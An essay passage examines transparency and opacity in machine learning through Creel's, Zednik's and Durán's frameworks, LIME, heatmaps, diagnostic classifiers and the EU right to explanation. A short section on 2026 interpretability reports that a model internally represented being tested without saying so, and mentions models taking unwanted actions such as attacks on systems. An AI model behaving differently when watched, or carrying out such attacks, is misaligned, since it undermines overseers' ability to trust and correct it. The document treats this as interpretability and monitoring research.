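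Structural transparency can occur without functional transparency under a weaker definition, which requires only knowing how each part of a program affects the next. In genetic programming, a computer produces many candidate programs, keeps the most successful, and then mutates and recombines them. A programmer could study the final program and learn how each part affects the next, yet still be unable to state the overall rule it follows.

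### A deep neural network

Creel notes in a footnote that functional transparency in machine learning covers at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one the system learns. She encourages others to draw further distinctions within her three forms where they help. The table does so by applying each form separately to training and to the use of the learned model.

| Form | Training | Use of the learned model |
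|---|---|---|
| Functional | Engineers chose the learning algorithm and know it | Usually nobody can state the rule that the model follows |
| Structural | Engineers can study how the code carries out the learning algorithm, though ready-made software may hide errors | In a small network, a person can follow the arithmetic from the weights to the output, but not easily say what each unit contributes |
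| Run | Depends on records of the training data and the hardware | Depends on records of the input, the weights and the hardware |

A perceptron, a simple network from the 1950s, works like Burrell's spam filter. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This rule is the whole learned algorithm, and mathematicians have proved what such networks can learn. Their results rarely apply to deep networks, which have many layers and different kinds of units. Given a deep network's weights and an image, a patient person could still calculate every unit's response. According to Creel, she would not know why the network classified the image correctly, and so would lack functional transparency.

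As with Burrell's digit network, the process need not be opaque to her under Humphreys' 2009 definition. The term "functional transparency" names something that his definition includes only if the learned algorithm is itself a relevant element.

### A simple model around one decision

Researchers in explainable AI develop techniques that make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these techniques are separate from the model and are applied once it is finished, producing post hoc explanations. Creel discusses one such technique, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016.

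Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how it works. LIME starts with one input, such as a rejected loan application, and creates many variations of it, for example with a higher salary or a smaller debt. It runs the original model on each variation. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to the results, giving more weight to variations that are close to the original input. In a common version, this means choosing *g* to make

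Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where *f* is the original model, z is a variation and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original input. The user sees the few features that matter most in *g*. In a medical example, a doctor might learn that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of a diagnosis of flu.

Creel holds that this list provides a type of functional transparency because it gives a high-level account of the decision. She grants that the original system never builds a linear model and that LIME does not show how that system works internally.

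An example shows why the label is questionable. Suppose a system multiplies two features, so that f = x₁x₂. Near the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the best linear approximation is 3x₁ + x₂ − 3, which makes the first feature look three times as important as the second. Near x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, it is x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, and the ranking reverses. Both approximations are accurate near their own cases. At x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = 3.1, for instance, the system gives 3.41 and the first approximation gives 3.40. But neither shows that the system multiplies the features, which a person with functional transparency would know.

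The verdict also conflicts with Creel's objection to tracing a single path. If understanding one path is not enough to make a program transparent, a list of reasons for one decision should not be enough either. It would be more accurate to say that LIME gives evidence about how the learned algorithm behaves near one input. Creel is more cautious in her dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), where she argues that highlighting the most influential parts of an input will mislead people unless they also have an explanation of why the other parts are irrelevant and why the output stays stable under small changes.

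### Rationalisation or idealisation

Other critics reject post hoc explanations altogether. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, wrote in 2021 that such explanations are "fool's gold" and provide only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they give may not be the reasons behind the prediction. As Fleisher reconstructs the objection, the explaining model computes a different function from the original and sometimes makes different predictions, so it probably provides no significant understanding.

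Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the inference. Scientific models also misrepresent things on purpose. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. It falsely assumes that the molecules do not attract each other. Students still understand gases better after learning it, and it is easier to use than the more accurate van der Waals equation. Fleisher regards LIME's linear model as the same kind of idealisation. It is simple enough to grasp, it shows which features made no important difference by leaving them out, and it focuses on the small changes that a loan applicant might make.

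One of his examples is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background. An explanation that reveals this to developers has some value, even if the classifier never computed anything linear.

The analogy is weaker where people do not know how far they can trust the idealisation. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law fails. Users of LIME can compare its linear model with the original on any number of inputs, but agreement on predictions does not show which features drove the decision. Fleisher cites work from 2022 in which different explanation methods often disagreed about the most important features, and work from 2020 in which some methods could be deliberately manipulated. He concludes that successful uses may be rare so far but are possible in principle.

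His defence answers the general objection, but each use of such a method still needs its own evidence. This evidence matters most for people such as loan applicants. Fleisher holds that a bank owes a refused applicant the true reason, so it should not cite low income as a convenient approximation if something else decided the case. The defence also does not justify Creel's classification of LIME, because an idealisation can help people understand a system without telling them which algorithm the system carries out.

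### Dumbbells with arms

Creel's other example is DeepDream, a Google tool for showing what an image-recognition network has learned. As she describes it, the researchers started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed it, each time keeping the change that the network rated as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suspected that none of the network's training pictures showed a dumbbell without an arm. In such cases they typically retrain the network, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells alone, because they cannot easily find the group of units to correct.

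The researchers treated the arms as an artefact. Creel notes that this was partly a value judgement, since people make dumbbells for lifting and an arm could reasonably belong to the concept. She classifies the gain as run transparency, because the researchers learned something about the training data from the pictures that they would probably not have noticed from the network's correct answers.

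This seems right only if the "run" is the training run, whose input data are the training pictures. Even then, the arms are only a clue, and somebody would have to check the training data to confirm it. The pictures show more directly which features the learned model responds to in any image it is given. That is closer to functional transparency of the learned model. The classification depends on the distinction between training and use, which Creel draws for functional transparency but not for run transparency.

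### Reliability without transparency

Juan Durán, who co-authored the 2018 proposal for computational reliabilism, holds that people can be justified in believing an output without transparency. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the proposal from simulations to machine learning. He now defines a reliable system as one that tends to produce true or scientifically valid outputs over an appropriate range of cases. He counts technical tests, expert knowledge and scrutiny by research communities as evidence of reliability.

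Durán argues that transparency can even lend support to a bad system. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. A transparent version would show which facial features led to each label. Durán argues that this would not justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category that nobody can infer from a face.

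The example shows that transparency is not sufficient for justified belief, but Creel never claimed that it was. It also raises a problem for Durán's definition of reliability. If the network were right 95% of the time across a wide population, it would seem to count as reliable under that definition. Durán doubts that it would be as accurate on larger and more varied data, but his main objection is that it classifies people by their faces alone. To make that objection, he has to know something about how the network classifies people.

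Knowing that a system is reliable also does not explain its rare failures. Humphreys later defended a form of reliabilism, and Durán credits him with warning that errors too rare to affect the statistics may still be serious. A doctor who knows that a diagnostic system is usually right has a reason to trust it, but she cannot recognise the patient for whom it is wrong without some of the transparency that Creel wants to preserve.

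### Changes to Humphreys' definition

Creel treats Humphreys' 2004 and 2009 definitions as equivalent. She notes that the later one seems to require only that the agent identify the relevant elements, but argues that Humphreys still explains it in terms of stepping through a process. This reading has some support. As Beisbart points out, Humphreys wrote in 2009 that no human can "examine and justify every element" of a simulation's computations.

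The two definitions can nevertheless classify the same process differently. A programmer might know every line of a badly kludged program, including which fixes have no justification. She may then know all the relevant elements of a run, in which case the run is not opaque to her in the 2009 sense. It is still not transparent in the 2004 sense, because some of its steps are not methodologically acceptable.

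Creel considers only skilled creators and users, which excludes much of the variation between individuals that Humphreys allows with his agent X. She also drops his time t. She divides what people know about a system into the algorithm, the code and the run, whereas Humphreys had a single set of relevant elements. She also allows transparency to be partial, since knowing any one of the three can be enough for a particular task.

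But Creel's discussion of LIME again involves differences between people. She argues that a step-by-step trace of a diagnostic system would be useless to doctors, although the people who maintain the system could use it to find errors. Both groups are skilled users or creators, and both would receive the same information. Her three forms of transparency describe that information but do not explain why it would help only one group.

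## Zednik's framework of people and questions

Creel's doctor and maintainer need different information about the same diagnostic system. Zednik attributes such differences to people's roles. The doctor bases decisions on the system's output, while the maintainer has to repair the system. Zednik uses these roles to judge which explainable AI techniques make a finished model transparent, and to whom.

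### Relevance as the power to explain

Zednik keeps the idea in Humphreys' 2009 definition that a system is opaque only relative to some agent, and that its opacity consists in what that agent does not know. He replaces Humphreys' word "process" with "system". This suits his purpose, because a bank uses its loan system for years and most people who deal with it care about more than a single run. His examples of elements are still parts of a process, such as a step between input and output.

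Humphreys left open which elements are relevant. For Zednik, a relevant element is one that is "not only known to the agent" but that the agent can also cite to explain another element or the system's output. Taken literally, this makes opacity impossible, because an agent would know every relevant element by definition, and a system would be transparent even to someone who knew nothing about it. Zednik cannot mean this, since he later advises agents to *seek* knowledge of relevant elements. He presumably means elements that an agent could cite if she knew them. The quoted phrase appears in both the March 2019 preprint and the revised version, so it is not a slip in a first draft.

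Another change matters more. Humphreys required knowledge of *all* the relevant elements. Zednik thinks that physical parts, mathematical states and reasons can all explain what a system does, and that none of them is more real than the others. Hardly anyone could know all of these, so he requires only an "appropriate set", which depends mainly on the person's role. He gives no formula, but if A(S, r) is the set appropriate to role r for a system S, his account comes to roughly this:

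Opaque(S, X, r, t) ⇔ there is at least one e in A(S, r) such that X does not know e at t.

Zednik also changes Humphreys' definition by reading essential opacity practically, as a matter of time, money and computing power. Humphreys tied it to "the nature of X", and an agent's money is not part of its nature. If analysing a large model cost ten million euros, the model could be essentially opaque to a consumer charity but not to a wealthy company, although both employ human beings. Greif also reads the term practically and calls opacity essential when an agent has no realistic means of overcoming its constraints. That seems right for limits of memory and attention, which are both practical and part of human nature. A lack of money is different because a donation could remedy it without changing the agent's nature.

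### What, why, how and where

The four questions in the framework come from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which sets out three levels at which scientists can explain an information-processing system. At the computational level, they ask what the system does and why. At the algorithmic level, they ask how it does this, and at the implementational level, where in the hardware it happens. Marr also applied the levels to a supermarket cash register, and Zednik takes this as a reason to think they will work for other machines.

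To answer a what-question, one describes the function *f* that turns the system's input states into output states. For a why-question, one shows that *f* corresponds to a regularity *f′* in the world. In a loan system, *f* turns the values of variables such as INCOME into a value of RISK, and *f′* is the relation between people's actual incomes and how reliably they repay. To answer a how-question, one finds the intermediate states

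s(in) → s₁ → s₂ → … → s(out),

and to answer a where-question, one finds the physical components that realise them.

### One loan and six roles

Zednik takes his roles from a 2018 taxonomy by Tomsett and colleagues, along with their example of a bank's loan system. The system was trained on the data and repayment records of earlier applicants, and it estimates the risk of lending to a new applicant. Suppose its output for her is 0.794.

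| Role | In the example | What the person needs to know | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the data | Dates of birth go in as YYYYMMDD, and RISK is the output to pass on | What |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides | 0.794 means a fairly high risk | Why |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors, such as a low income, led to the result | Why |
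| Data-subject | An earlier applicant | Which of her personal data the training set contains | Why |
| Creator | The engineer who builds or maintains the system | Which internal variables lie between the data and 0.794, and sometimes which hardware | How, where |
| Examiner | A regulator or auditor | Whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a risk | Why |

The engineer has the hardest task, because the system probably does more than add up age and income. Zednik imagines that it has learned categories close to "honest" or "foolhardy". An applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme might look unremarkable to a bank employee, but the system might class him as foolhardy and therefore risky. To change such results, an engineer would have to find that category and work out what it does.

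"Why" covers two different questions in Zednik's scheme. The executor needs to know what 0.794 stands for, and the applicant needs to know what led to it. Zednik groups the two because both relate the system's states to features of the world, but an answer to one does not answer the other, since an employee can know that 0.794 means high risk without knowing the reason for the score. The earlier applicant fits the scheme least well, because a list of her stored data doesn't explain the system's behaviour unless she also learns what effect the data had.

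Zednik is inconsistent about which questions examiners ask. He first assigns them why-questions, but in his conclusion he assigns them how-questions. Examiners may need to ask both. For example, an examiner can change the birthplace on an application and see whether the score changes. But if the system infers birthplace from other data, such as the home address, she may have to study the system's internal variables.

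Where-questions usually matter to creators, but other people may ask them too. Applicants may want to know which country a company stores their data in, because laws differ between countries. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, investigators may need to find the component that holds the data from the moments before the crash.

### Looking out instead of in

Zednik argues that to answer why-questions, people have to look at the environment in which the system learned or now operates, although those who speak of a "black box" tend to assume that they have to look inside it. He uses the story, probably apocryphal, of a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Nobody could find this error from the network's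 weights without also considering what the photographs showed.

Greif supports this by comparing the computational elements of a model to letters of the alphabet, which don't individually represent anything in the way a single brushstroke in a painting can. A person could know how every element works and still not know what the model represents.

The answer to a why-question is about the environment, but some of the evidence for it has to come from the system. The two sets of photographs may have differed in many ways besides the weather, and only tests or an analysis of the network could establish which difference it used.

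### Three techniques from 2018

Zednik matched his questions to techniques that were new when he wrote. One of them, input heatmapping, highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of making heatmaps for neural networks, the computer starts at the output and assigns responsibility backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. In the simplest version, each unit passes its responsibility R back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

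Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activity of unit *i* and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit *j*. If two units contributed 6 and 2 to a unit with a responsibility of 4, they receive 3 and 1.

A heatmap can help a teller answer a what-question. For instance, it can show that a wrongly formatted date of birth, rather than a misspelt surname, probably caused an absurd score. It helps with a why-question only if the highlighted parts look like something recognisable. In one of Zednik's examples, the highlighted pixels resemble a handwritten 2, and he concludes that the network answered "2" because the image depicts a 2.

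That conclusion is premature because the image already looked like a 2. A method that only traced the pen strokes would highlight the same pixels whatever the network had learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that such methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

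To answer how-questions, researchers can look for feature detectors, which are internal units that respond reliably to a feature, respond to almost nothing else, and affect the output. Zednik's example is the tree units that Bau and colleagues found in picture-generating networks. By changing these units, the researchers could add or remove trees, and they improved the pictures by switching off units that produced unwanted textures. This is much better evidence than a resemblance, because the researchers changed the units and observed the effect. On neuromorphic hardware, which has physical counterparts of a network's units, the same discovery could also answer a where-question.

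When many units share a task, researchers can train a diagnostic classifier, a second network that tries to read particular information from the activity of the first. Hupkes and colleagues used this method on networks that evaluate arithmetic expressions from left to right, such as (5-((2-3)+7)). A network could work out each bracket as it closes, or it could keep a running total and flip the signs where necessary:

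- Recursive strategy: 2 − 3 = **−1**, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1.
- Cumulative strategy: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = **6**, then 6 − 7 = −1.

Both strategies give a final answer of −1, so the answer does not show which one the network follows. After reading the 3, however, the network should hold −1 if it follows the recursive strategy and 6 if it follows the cumulative one. The classifiers' outputs fitted the cumulative strategy better.

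Hupkes and colleagues compared explicit alternatives, as Méloux and colleagues recommend. But they had to think of both strategies beforehand, and a third might have fitted better. A classifier can also find information that a network contains but does not use. Zednik adds that a classifier, unlike a feature detector, gives engineers no obvious way to change the network's behaviour.

### Interpretability in 2026

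Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, which would mean answering every how-question about them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Investigators also need to find out what led models to unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

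Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method indicated that the model's internal activity sometimes represented that it was being tested when its output did not mention this.

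Unlike a diagnostic classifier, this method does not require researchers to guess in advance what they will find. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can be plausible but false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check their findings. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

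Zednik had wondered whether explainable AI would stop describing networks in terms of recognisable features and turn to mathematical approximation. These translations instead move towards recognisable features. One of the techniques he discussed, layer-wise relevance propagation, is also still used in newer ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it in a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

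Researchers still disagree about how much they can learn from individual units. Zednik expected large networks to spread most tasks over many units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. For example, he thinks a well-known neuron that seemed to mix unrelated things, cats and cars, responds to a V shape found in both.

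*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, includes two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since a person may know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what those neurons do together.

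### Whether roles settle what is relevant

Beisbart objected that if relevance depended on an agent's own interests, a process would not be opaque to anyone incurious about it. Basing relevance on the agent's role answers this objection. A teller may take no interest in date formats, but her job requires her to know them, so her ignorance of them counts as opacity.

However, somebody has to decide what each role involves. A bank could instruct its back-office staff to reject every applicant with a score above 0.7. They would no longer need to know what 0.794 means, and the system would become transparent to them only because the bank had made their job simpler. Roles can also be too broad. Examiners who check data security need different knowledge of the system from examiners who look for discrimination. Greif notes that in many cases there is no universal standard of what counts as relevant.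 Zednik's roles improve on Humphreys' definition by providing a local standard, but its quality depends on how well each role is defined.

People in the same role also differ. Zednik grants that background knowledge, training and preferences affect which explanations a person can understand, but he sets these differences aside. This is a considerable omission, because the X in Humphreys' definition is an individual. Two applicants may receive the same breakdown of their scores, and only the one who has studied statistics may understand it.

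The formula given earlier seems to solve this problem, since the role r determines what someone needs to know and X determines whether she knows it. But Zednik also says that people who understand less about programming need different elements, not just a clearer account of the same ones. The two applicants might then need different elements even though they have the same role, so the set of elements would have to depend on X as well as r.

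Greif asks whether opacity belongs to systems or to people's situations. In Zednik's framework, it belongs to people's situations, because no system is opaque in itself. Greif agrees that opacity concerns particular agents and processes, but also argues that developers build deep networks with no regard for what people could learn from them. These points are compatible. The loan system's design helps explain why so many people find it opaque, and a bank can reduce the opacity by changing the system or by informing the person.

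### What a refused applicant may ask

Zednik claims that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles affected people to ask why a system produced a result, but not what it computes or how it does so. He finds this reasonable because people's data belong to them, while the data structures and procedures belong to the company. He also acknowledges a dispute about whether the regulation contains a right to explanation.

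The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the credit agency used "and how they have been used". The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In Zednik's bank an employee makes the final decision, so an applicant's rights there may depend on how much that employee really decides.

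The customer has a right to know how in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that she has one in Zednik's technical sense. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both a bare formula and a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can find this out by varying the inputs, without knowing any intermediate states. The statement "with €300 more a month, you would have been accepted" describes the function *f*, so it partly answers a what-question, which Zednik thought she had no right to ask.

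His argument from ownership is weaker. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the regulation. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case.

The customer also had a practical reason to ask about the procedure. The phone company had turned her down as not creditworthy, but the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, later sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The agency also told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the two results did differ, the agency has to explain the difference, which it could not do with a list of the factors it had considered.
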